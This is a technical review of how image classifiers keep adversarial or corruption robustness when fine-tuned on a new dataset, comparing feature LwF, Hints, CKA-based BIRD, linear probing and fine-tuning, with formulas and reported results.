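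Shafahi and colleagues compute g₀(x) once for each training image and store it. This saves a pass through the original network at every step, but it rules out the usual random alterations of training images, because the stored features don't fit the altered copies well enough. They found that the robust features of an image and its altered copy were about 5.5 apart on average, which is too large a distance to ignore.

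An intermediate option is to preserve only the features that the old task needs. *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning* (Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues, 2017) trains a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it, on the old task's features. It then trains on the new task with the output LwF loss plus a penalty on changes in the code. Features that the code leaves out can change freely. Training the autoencoder requires the old task's data, so the method can't be applied to a downloaded network whose training data is private.

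### Hints

Hints began as a way to compress networks. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) used a wide, shallow teacher network to train a thinner, deeper student. They chose a middle layer of the teacher, the hint layer, and a middle layer of the student, the guided layer. Later work also calls the hint layer the guiding layer.

The two layers usually have different sizes, and nothing makes the student's tenth feature correspond to the teacher's tenth. A regressor r, a small trainable mapping, therefore translates the student's activations into the teacher's:

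L_hint = ½‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Here u(x) is the output of the teacher's hint layer and v(x) is the output of the student's guided layer. Training adjusts the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer, while the teacher stays fixed.

Romero and colleagues use a convolutional regressor, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. If the student's layer has 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid and the teacher's has 192 channels on a 6 × 6 grid, a fully connected regressor would need about 28 million weights, while a convolutional one would need about 111,000.

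The original method uses the hint loss only to pretrain the student. The first stage starts from random weights and minimises L_hint alone. The second stage discards the regressor and trains the whole student on the true labels and the teacher's softened outputs. Romero and colleagues also tried guiding the middle layer of a 19-layer student with the true labels instead of the teacher's activations. That network failed to learn, whether they trained the two stages in turn or together.

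The compression results were good for their time. On CIFAR-10, a student with 2.5 million weights reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for its teacher, which had 9 million weights. A student 36 times smaller than the teacher reached 89.0%. On handwritten digits, a student with 30,000 weights had an error rate of 1.9% with ordinary training, 0.65% with the teacher's outputs alone and 0.51% with hints as well. In these experiments, the student learned the teacher's own task from the same kind of images, which is much easier than transferring robustness to another dataset.

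Pogoncheff and Beyeler adapt Hints for transfer by using a linear regressor and treating the mean squared error as a penalty whose strength they tune. The teacher, a network trained to resist corruption, processes the student's clean images even though it has never learned the student's classes.

LwF and Hints may both penalise a squared distance between features, but LwF compares the network with its own starting point, while Hints compares it with a teacher that may have a different architecture and a different task. The LwF penalty starts at zero and can only limit change, so it can't add anything the pretrained network lacked. The hint loss normally starts high, and the student must change to reduce it.

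Under LwF, the robust network must learn the new task, so its features need to be good enough for that task or adaptable enough to become so. Under Hints, the student can start with good features for the new task and get its robustness from a smaller or narrower teacher. Training then has to reconcile the student's features with those of a teacher that may not represent the new classes well.

The names don't always follow this division. *Continual Learning in Predictive Autoscaling* (Hao, Chu and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the load on the payment company Alipay's servers with a network that is updated as new data arrives. Its "hint" is the intermediate output of the same network before the update, with no regressor, so the hint loss is a form of feature LwF. The method couldn't use output LwF's softened probabilities because the network predicts a number rather than class probabilities.

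### Matching the relations between images

Feature LwF and Hints compare two networks one image at a time, whereas Pogoncheff and Beyeler's own method, BIRD, compares the relations between images. If the teacher gives two images similar features, the student should too, but its features need not match the teacher's.

The measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. For a batch of n images, let X hold the student's features, with one row per image, and let Y hold the teacher's. After subtracting each feature's average over the batch,

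CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) over all pairs of images i and j. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two n × n tables, one for each network, that list the dot product of every pair of images. It lies between 0 and 1. The tables have the same size however many features each network has, so no regressor is necessary. BIRD minimises

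α · task loss + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA)

The BIRD paper and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) both mistakenly print the formula with the two norms in the denominator squared. With the extra squares, a network compared with itself would generally not score 1. Halving all the student's features would quadruple its score, so a loss built on that formula would reward shrinking the features without limit.

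With the correct formula, rotating all the features or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good measure should behave this way. They prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many features as images, provided the feature vectors of different images are linearly independent. Small batches often meet these conditions. The scale of each direction also matters because gradient descent learns faster along directions with large variation.

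*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the usual estimate of CKA is also too high when the batch is small. If two networks each have k random features, unrelated to the other's, their CKA on n images is roughly k / (k + n), which is 0.94 for 2,048 features and a batch of 128. A high CKA on one batch is therefore weak evidence that the student has acquired the teacher's structure. The inflation is smaller for real features because they are strongly correlated, and it matters less for training, which depends more on how the loss changes than on its level.

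### Rotating the features

A rotation of the features shows how these losses differ. Suppose three images have the features (3, 1), (1, −2) and (−4, 1), and training rotates them all by 90 degrees, to (−1, 3), (2, 1) and (−1, −4). The rotation loses no information, because a head rotated with the features gives the same scores as before. Suppose also that the old head has two classes, whose scores are the first and second features.

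| Loss | Value before the rotation | Value after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature LwF, average distance | 0 | 4.49 |
| Hints, once the regressor has learned the rotation | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − CKA | 0 | 0 |
| Output LwF on the first image, old head fixed | 0.58 | 1.59 |
| Output LwF on the first image, old head rotated too | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Feature LwF gives a large penalty because it compares the coordinates directly. A 90-degree turn moves each feature vector by √2 times its length. The Hints regressor can learn to turn the features back, after which nothing remains to penalise. CKA depends only on dot products, which are the same as before: 1, −11 and −6 for the three pairs of images. (The formula with the extra squares would give a CKA of 1/730 both before and after.)

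The output LwF penalty depends on whether the old head can adapt. If the head stays fixed, the first image's old-class probabilities change from 88% and 12% to 2% and 98%. If the head can adapt, it can turn with the features and restore the original probabilities. The penalty for that image is then 0.58, which is its minimum because this penalty can reach zero only when the recorded probabilities are all zeros and ones.

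Feature LwF penalises even a harmless rotation of the features, but this matters little because the network starts with the original features and nothing in particular pushes it to rotate them. With a separately trained teacher, however, the coordinates are arbitrary, so comparing features directly would make no sense even between two equally good networks.

However, a loss that ignores rotations can miss severe feature distortion. Suppose training rotates the features of the training images but leaves those of unfamiliar images unchanged. Hints and CKA, computed on the training images alone, would still give a loss of zero, while feature LwF would penalize the change. Hints with a linear regressor can miss even more than CKA, because the regressor can also undo uneven stretching of the features, as long as no direction collapses completely.

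### A penalty in the two-number example

In the linear example behind Kumar and colleagues' theory, the extractor is b = (1, 1), the true rule is (2, 2) and the only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 2. Plain FT from a zero head predicted 1.25 instead of 2 on the unseen input (0, 1). The feature of the training input is b₁, so a squared feature penalty gives the loss

(v·b₁ − 2)² + λ(b₁ − 1)²

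Both terms are zero at b₁ = 1 and v = 2, and for any positive λ this is the only minimum. The prediction on (0, 1) is then 2, which is correct. The penalty is computed only on the training input, yet it prevents distortion everywhere, even when training starts from a bad head. With a small λ, the weights first move close to FT's solution and then move slowly back along the curve v·b₁ = 2 to the minimum, so stopping early would leave some distortion.

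The penalty also works when the features are slightly wrong. With extractor (1, 1, 1), true weights (2, 2.2, 2) and training data for the first two inputs, a very small λ and long training fit the data perfectly and predict 2.10 on the third input. LP-FT gave the same prediction, and FT gave 1.46. With poor features, the penalty has the same weakness as LP. If the extractor is (1, 2) and the true weights are (2, 2), the prediction on the unseen input is 4.

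Output LwF is less effective in this example if the old head can adapt. Suppose the old head u starts at 1, so that the old network outputs 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a squared penalty keeps the old output on the training input at 1. Without a warm-up, training conserves v² + u² − b₁² and ends at b₁ ≈ 1.50, v ≈ 1.34 and u ≈ 0.67, whatever the value of λ. Both outputs are then correct on the training input, but on (0, 1) the new output is 1.34 instead of 2 and the old output has fallen from 1 to 0.67. Freezing the old head would correct both errors. A warm-up would too, because v would start at 2 and no weights would change after that.

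### Why other inputs can still drift in a deep network

The feature penalty works in the example because b₂ never changes, but in a deep network familiar and unfamiliar images share weights. Suppose the feature is c·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), where all three weights start at 1. If c rises to 1.25 and a₁ falls to 0.8, the feature of (1, 0) is still 1 and the penalty is still zero. But the feature of (0, 1) has risen to 1.25, so a head with weight 2 now predicts 2.5 instead of 2. The penalty doesn't rule out such a point, and whether training ends there depends on the optimiser and the other terms in the loss.

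Rannen Triki and colleagues describe the same gap for output LwF. Ideally, the method would protect the old task by matching the old outputs on old images, but it matches them on new images. These are a good substitute if the two kinds of image have similar distributions. If they don't, the method doesn't directly guarantee performance on the old task. Li and Hoiem's result with handwritten digits is an example, and they list bounding old-task performance as an open theoretical problem.

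One remedy is to compute the penalty on more varied images. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, argue that the images of a single task occupy only a small part of CLIP's feature space, so a penalty computed on them can't keep the rest from changing. They fine-tuned CLIP on eleven datasets in turn, penalizing changes in how well each image matched a range of text descriptions. Average accuracy over the sequence was 69.2% when they computed the penalty on ImageNet photographs and 66.5% when they used the current task's images.

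The ImageNet photographs gave almost no benefit over the current task's images on datasets that CLIP had not yet trained on, which is where the argument of Zheng and colleagues would most lead one to expect it. Accuracy on those datasets was 56.8% with the photographs and 56.7% with the current images, compared with 44.6% for fine-tuning without a penalty. The text may explain this, since both versions used descriptions of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When Zheng and colleagues kept the photographs but used only the current task's class names, accuracy fell to 51.8%, so variety in the text mattered more than variety in the images.

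If no suitable photographs are available, the penalty can be computed on generated images. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures from a broad list of class names, as a substitute for CLIP's private pretraining data.

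## Can an adversarially robust network stay robust when retrained on clean data?

A robust network can keep part of its robustness if its features stay close to the original ones, but plain fine-tuning on clean images often removes most of it. In the main experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, learning without forgetting applied to the features (feature LwF) gave about 7 points more clean accuracy than a frozen feature extractor, with the same robustness.

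The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks the current network at every step and trains it on the altered images. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges every colour value in the direction that raises the loss and clips the total change to the bound ε. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. Generating the attacks can make training ten times slower, and adversarial training also needs a lot of data.

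### Why clean training undoes robustness

Suppose an image consists of two numbers and its label y is +1 or −1. The first number equals y for 90% of images and −y for the rest. The second is always 0.1y, so its sign always matches the label. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. A robust extractor with weights (1, 0) uses only the first number and is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

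Linear probing can't make the network use the second number again, but fine-tuning can, and it does so because using that number reduces the remaining errors. With weights (1, 20), the feature is 3y or y, so clean accuracy rises from 90% to 100%. But the attacker can now shift the feature by 4.2, enough to make every answer wrong, so accuracy under attack falls from 90% to zero.

Li and colleagues propose a similar explanation for what happens when fine-tuning starts from an ordinary vision transformer. They fine-tuned one on clean images from Caltech256, a set of object photographs, and attacked it repeatedly during training with a very small bound of 1/255. With several of their methods, including full fine-tuning, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% in the first 400 steps, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy reached about 90%.

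### Retraining the last blocks

To find which layers make a network robust, Shafahi and colleagues took networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on clean images from the same dataset, keeping the other blocks frozen. They then did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on up to the whole network.

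Before retraining, accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255 was 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Retraining only the final blocks preserved this accuracy and even raised it slightly, but retraining earlier blocks as well caused a sudden drop. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes mainly from the feature extractor and that a new head trained on clean images can inherit it.

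### Linear probes on robust features

They next trained linear probes on new datasets, using only clean images. The table compares ordinary source networks with adversarially trained ones. The perturbation bound was 8/255 for the CIFAR sources and 5/255 for ImageNet.

| Source → target | Clean accuracy, ordinary source | Clean accuracy, robust source | Accuracy under attack, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
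| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 11.6 |
| Half the CIFAR-100 classes → the other half | 71.4 | 58.5 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.8 | 68.9 | 15.2 |

Probes on ordinary features had essentially no accuracy under attack. Robust features lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 13 points with the CIFAR sources but only 2 to 4 with ImageNet, whose features are much broader. In the third row, the images are the same kind as in source training and only the classes are new. Even so, accuracy under attack was 15.9%, compared with 25.2% for a probe on the source's own classes.

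Adversarial training on the target dataset gave much more robustness than the probes that transferred between whole datasets, which reached 39% to 51% of its robust accuracy. Adversarial training reached 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. With the ImageNet architecture and a perturbation size of 5/255, it reached 53.1% and 29.5%.

Which method is more robust depends on how much labeled data is available. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared the clean linear probe with adversarial fine-tuning, both starting from the robust ImageNet network. With very few images per class, the probe was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust, but the probe was still more accurate on clean images and took about a third of the computation.

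They also tried heads with several layers. On ordinary ImageNet features, a head with five hidden layers appeared slightly robust, with 6.6% accuracy under PGD-20, while a linear head had none. This result was misleading because the deeper head fitted the training data so confidently that the loss barely changed, which left little gradient for the attack to use. A Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, whose loss doesn't flatten in this way, reduced its accuracy to zero. On robust features, the deeper heads stayed robust under the CW attack too.

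### The feature LwF sweep

Shafahi and colleagues then used feature LwF for the CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 transfer. They trained the head alone for 10,000 steps and all the weights for another 10,000. The last column shows accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

| Penalty strength λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20, ε = 8/255 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
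| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 | 17.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 | 0.25 |
| Frozen robust extractor | 72.05 | 17.70 | 0.25 |
| Frozen ordinary extractor | 83.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row is effectively LP-FT, because the penalty is negligible. Starting from a trained head therefore didn't protect adversarial robustness here, although it often protects accuracy under natural shifts. At λ = 0.005, the network is as robust as the frozen extractor and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images. Raising λ further lowers clean accuracy by another 6 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1 point.

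At λ = 0.1, accuracy under attack is 0.9 points higher than with the frozen extractor. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of this gain to higher clean accuracy, since a network that classifies more clean images correctly has more correct answers that can survive an attack. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy is almost the same in the two rows. At λ = 0.005 the ratio is slightly lower, so an attack overturns a slightly larger share of the correct answers, even though accuracy under attack is equal to the frozen extractor's.

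Data augmentation complicates the comparison. The frozen rows used randomly altered training images and the LwF rows didn't, because LwF relied on stored features. A very strong penalty should behave much like freezing, so comparing the λ = 0.1 row with the frozen extractor gives a rough idea of how much augmentation matters. Clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher with λ = 0.1 here, but it was 3.3 points lower in the transfer between halves of CIFAR-100. Augmentation might account for a few points in either direction, but probably not for all 7.

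The gain was smaller for the transfer between halves. With λ = 0.01, feature LwF reached 63.3% accuracy on clean images and 15.7% under attack, compared with 58.5% and 15.9% for the frozen extractor. Shafahi and colleagues also used the penalty to retrain a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images. Clean accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.7%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 23%.

Even at the best settings, the transferred CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than four in five images under attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 baseline had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack, both higher than feature LwF at λ = 0.005. Someone with 50,000 labelled images and enough computation for adversarial training would have little reason to use the transferred network.

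### What stronger attacks show

The sweep used only PGD-20, though Shafahi and colleagues checked many of their other results with CW. The current standard is AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. It doesn't seem to have been run on these networks, but Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, give results under both PGD and AutoAttack for comparable methods. They started from a Swin transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet and adapted it by adversarial fine-tuning or linear probing, which use attacked training images instead of clean ones.

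| Dataset and bound | FT, PGD-10 | FT, AutoAttack | LP, PGD-10 | LP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds, 4/255 | 39.3 | 32.4 | 69.0 | 52.8 |
| Dog breeds, 8/255 | 24.5 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Flowers, 4/255 | 68.4 | 64.6 | 62.4 | 49.3 |
| Flowers, 8/255 | 48.4 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 32.8 |

AutoAttack found many failures that PGD had missed, especially in the linear probes. The probes lost between 21% and 23% of their measured robustness, and the fully fine-tuned networks lost between 6% and 18%. The frozen extractors were still robust, but less so than PGD had indicated. The AutoAttack figures come from random samples of 1,000 test images, so small differences mean little.

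If the same proportion held for Shafahi and colleagues' frozen extractor, its accuracy would fall from 17.7% to about 14%. This is only a guess, because their head was trained on clean images and their attack took twice as many steps. The 7-point gain from feature LwF is also less certain than it looks in the table, because a stronger attack might lower the two networks' accuracy by different amounts.

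### A bound on the robustness of a linear probe

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that robust features limit how much damage an attack can do to a linear probe. Their adversarial sensitivity (AS) score is the average distance that an attack can move the features g(x):

AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖, where ‖δ‖ < ε

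For the usual classification loss, they prove that

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ 2 · M · AS

where M is the length of the longest class weight vector in the head. A second theorem concerns individual images. The prediction for x can't change as long as the attack moves the features by less than

min over other classes j of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

Here f_y is the score of the predicted class and W_y is its weight vector. If the top class leads another class by 4 points and their weight vectors are 2 apart, the features have to move by at least 2 before the other class can score higher. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because moving the features by a distance d changes the gap between two scores by at most d times the distance between their weight vectors.

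The bounds hold however the network is trained, but they are loose. For a probe transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the second condition held for 13.4% of test images, all of which survived a PGD-20 attack. In total, 42.2% of test images survived. But Nern and colleagues estimated the largest feature movement by running an attack, so the 13.4% isn't a strict guarantee.

The first bound is a reason to keep the head's weights small. With weight regularization on the same transfer, M fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the extra loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Some of that improvement may not make the predictions more robust, because halving all the head's weights lowers the bound on the loss without changing any prediction or the second condition.

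The AS score needs no labels and no training on the new task, so it can be used to predict poor robustness before transfer. For a robust ImageNet network, the score was 1.3 on ImageNet and 2.8 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Linear probes kept 85% accuracy under attack on the landscapes and buildings, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues think the cause is the difference between ImageNet photographs and small images enlarged to the same size.

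They then compared LP, FT and LP-FT, all on clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-20.

| Robust source and bound | Target | LP | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Clothing | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Landscapes and buildings | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
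| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Clothing | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Landscapes and buildings | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

With the CIFAR-100 source, LP was the most robust on every target and had the lowest clean accuracy. FT and LP-FT lost nearly all the robustness on CIFAR-10, as in the first row of Shafahi and colleagues' table. LP's accuracy under attack was 42.2%, much higher than their 17.7%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Much of this difference is probably because the source network was newer and had different adversarial training, though the attack settings also differed.

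With the ImageNet source, the ranking reversed on the two sets of small images. The robust features were unstable there, so freezing them preserved little of value. Fine-tuning made them more stable, and on the clothing images LP-FT lowered the AS score from 53.2 to 5.1. Natural shifts show a similar pattern, in which freezing helps only if the features suit the new data.

These last results need some caution because a bound of 1/255 is very small. Li and colleagues' ordinary transformer had some accuracy at that strength without robust pretraining, and Nern and colleagues didn't include an ordinary ImageNet network for comparison. Some of the accuracy after fine-tuning may therefore not come from the robust pretraining. Nern and colleagues' probe on CIFAR-10 also did worse at 1/255 than Shafahi and colleagues' did at 5/255. This could be because the source networks differed or because the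 attacks handled enlarged images differently.

### Clean data against adversarial fine-tuning

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, measured how much robustness comes from the pretrained network and how much from adversarial fine-tuning. They adapted the same robust ImageNet networks with clean images and with adversarial images. On Caltech256, clean linear probing gave 87% of the robustness of adversarial linear probing. Clean full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer gave only about 1% of the robustness of adversarial full fine-tuning.

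Clean linear probing was at least 20 points more robust than the other clean methods on Caltech256, with similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it had no clear advantage under attack and was less accurate on clean images. To choose a method, Hua and colleagues suggest comparing the clean accuracy of an ordinary linear probe with that of full fine-tuning. If the two are close, the features suit the task, and adversarial linear probing is likely to preserve their robustness.

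They also proposed a robust version of LP-FT, called robust linear initialization, which uses attacked images in both stages. Compared with starting from a random head, it raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and accuracy under attack by 2.4 across five datasets. The gain was far larger on dog breeds at 4/255. Zhao and Bagchi's adversarial fine-tuning from a random head reached 69.1% on clean images and 39.3% under PGD-10, and with the robust initialization it reached 89.4% and 64.6%. So a good starting head helps preserve robustness, as long as the second stage doesn't train on clean images alone.

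Retraining on clean data is attractive partly because it is faster than adversarial training, but this advantage has shrunk. On Caltech256, Zhao and Bagchi needed 2.3 hours for ordinary full fine-tuning and 13.5 hours for the adversarial version with a seven-step attack. Using a one-step attack instead made training about four times faster and lowered robustness by 0.4 points at 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255, averaged over their datasets and methods. Adversarial linear probing with the one-step attack took 2.3 hours, the same as ordinary full fine-tuning. One-step attacks often fail when a network trains from scratch, but they were stable here because the source network was already robust.

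*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, dataset, loss and adaptation method, all with adversarial training on the new task. Full fine-tuning did best overall. Robust pretraining clearly did best when computation was limited, but ordinary supervised pretraining did best with 50 passes through the data. The benchmark's score also includes performance on clean and corrupted images, which may favour ordinary networks more than a test with attacks alone would.

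### Starting from an ordinary network

Most downloadable networks have no adversarial robustness to preserve. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), Chopra, Halbe and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and attacked it with perturbations of size 4/255. Plain fine-tuning and four methods meant to preserve CLIP's broader abilities all had 0.0% accuracy under attack. Four earlier adversarial methods reached 14% to 27%, but their clean accuracy was only 47% to 58%, compared with 74.9% for plain fine-tuning.

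The paper's own method, GRACE, trains small low-rank corrections while attacking both the images and the weights, and penalizes differences between an image's clean and attacked features. It reached 74.2% accuracy on clean images and 25.4% under attack, which suggests that most of the usual loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. However, the test used only one of AutoAttack's component attacks, so the robust accuracies may be too high.

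Adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary network can also fail. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that using full-strength attacks from the start delays learning of the new task, sometimes by more than 30 passes through the data. They instead start with clean images and gradually raise the attack strength. For a CLIP vision transformer learning car models with an attack strength of 4/255, this raised clean accuracy from 4.9% to 86.7% and accuracy under attack from 3.0% to 58.6%. But on dog breeds, the schedule lowered robustness by 3 to 5 points for the four networks not based on CLIP, while raising their clean accuracy.

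When the original network is not robust, a feature penalty is meant to protect clean accuracy, since the original features have no robustness to protect. *LORE* (2025) tests a simple penalty of this kind, which keeps CLIP's features for clean images near their original values during adversarial fine-tuning, and finds that it gives a poor trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Feature LwF avoids this conflict only because its reference network is already robust. Pogoncheff and Beyeler point out that it also assumes those robust features carry over to the new domain.

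Another option is to leave the pretrained network almost untouched and put a robust preprocessor in front of it. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) proves that the loss under attack on a new task is at most a combination of the clean loss and an adversarial contrastive loss that doesn't depend on the new task's labels. As in Nern and colleagues' bound, stable features limit how much an attack can raise the loss. Here the preprocessor has to provide that stability, so the large network doesn't need adversarial training.

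## Which method best carries corruption robustness to a new dataset?

A network trained to cope with noise, blur and bad weather can lose that ability when it learns a new dataset from clean images. In 2025, Pogoncheff and Beyeler compared six ways of preventing this. Theirs seems to be the only experiment that includes both Hints and feature LwF. Their own method, BIRD, preserved robustness best, followed by feature LwF. Both methods made modest gains and lost some accuracy on clean images.

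### The comparison

The source networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images with 15 of the corruption types in ImageNet-C. Each method then adapted them to a new dataset using only its clean images. The test set combined clean images with copies altered by the four remaining types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation, each at five levels of severity.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested three transfers: CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet (200 classes), and CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet. They used three architectures (MobileNetV2, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169) for each transfer and ran each method three times in each of the nine settings.

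The averages below are calculated from the paper's tables, which list the nine settings separately. The last two columns show single settings that differ from the averages. "All images" means clean and corrupted test images together, and "no transfer" means a network trained from scratch on the clean target images.

| Method | All images, average | Clean images, average | All images: MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | All images: ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet |
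|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 31.7 | 63.1 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| LP | 15.4 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 20.9 |
| FT | 31.9 | 63.3 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| LP-FT | 31.4 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| Hints | 32.0 | 62.9 | 21.3 | 20.7 |
| Feature LwF | 33.9 | 62.1 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| BIRD | 35.7 | 60.3 | 24.1 | 24.5 |

BIRD had the highest average in all nine settings, although its lead over feature LwF was only 0.01 points when transferring ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet. In run-by-run comparisons, BIRD beat feature LwF 26 times out of 27. Feature LwF beat Hints in every setting except transferring MobileNetV2 from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, where feature LwF did slightly worse than no transfer.

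The score for all images mostly reflects corrupted ones, because each clean image has 20 corrupted copies. If every copy counts equally, average accuracy on corrupted images is 30.2% without transfer, 32.5% with feature LwF and 34.5% with BIRD. BIRD gains 4.3 points on corrupted images but loses 2.8 on clean ones.

The best network to deploy depends on what share of its images will have corruptions like those in the test. On these averages, the ordinary network, which uses no transfer, is the best of the three below about 29%. Feature LwF is best between about 29% and 48%, and BIRD is best above that. BIRD beats the ordinary network above about 39%.

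### Why freezing and fine-tuning both failed

Linear probing failed because the source features were too narrow. A network trained to separate only ten classes can discard information that doesn't help separate them. On clean TinyImageNet images, probes on CIFAR-10 features reached 6% to 14% accuracy, and probes on CIFAR-100 features reached 25% to 32%, about half the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. Kumar and colleagues' probes did well because their features came from much broader pretraining.

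Some robustness carried over. When ResNet-18 was transferred from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, the linear probe had about half the clean accuracy of the untransferred network (28.2% against 55.3%) but was slightly more accurate over all test images. This comparison makes the features look more robust than they are, because a weak classifier tends to get only the easiest images right, and those probably survive corruption best.

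A network trained on only ten classes can support better linear probes than these. A probe on Shafahi and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 41.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 12% to 28% here. Differences in architecture or source training could explain the gap.

Full fine-tuning raised the average by only 0.2 points, both on clean images and over all images. The fine-tuned networks performed much like ones trained from scratch, which suggests that they retained little from the source training. The target datasets are large enough to train a network without pretraining, and training on clean images does not penalize a network for losing its resistance to noise or blur.

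In transfer from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, LP-FT beat the untransferred network by 2 to 3 points with all three architectures, but it did worse than that network in all six settings with CIFAR-10 as the source. It also had lower clean accuracy than plain FT in all nine settings. A likely explanation is that probing first keeps the network closer to its source features, as it did in Tomihari and Sato's experiments. The CIFAR-100 features were useful enough for the gain in robustness to outweigh the lost clean accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 features were not.

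The LP-FT results from CIFAR-10 are also less certain than the others, because in all six settings the first of the three runs scored higher than the other two, by up to 4.4 points. The method may have been sensitive to its training settings, as it was for Trivedi and colleagues.

### Broader source networks

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, studied the same problem with networks pretrained on ImageNet. They compared two ResNet-50s trained on altered images to resist corruption, one with ANT and the other with both DeepAug and AugMix, against an ordinary ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer of similar size that was also trained the ordinary way.

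They first froze each network and trained a new head for object detection or for segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. These heads are large networks themselves, so this method is more flexible than linear probing. The table shows the percentage of clean performance lost under corruption, as a simple average of the paper's results for noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

| Frozen network | Loss in object detection | Loss in segmentation |
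|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAug and AugMix | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Ordinary Swin transformer | 21.1 | 16.9 |

Much of the robustness of frozen ImageNet features thus transferred to the new dataset. But when Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost less accuracy under corruption than either robust ResNet-50. Broad source features evidently don't preserve corruption robustness if training on clean data can change all the weights.

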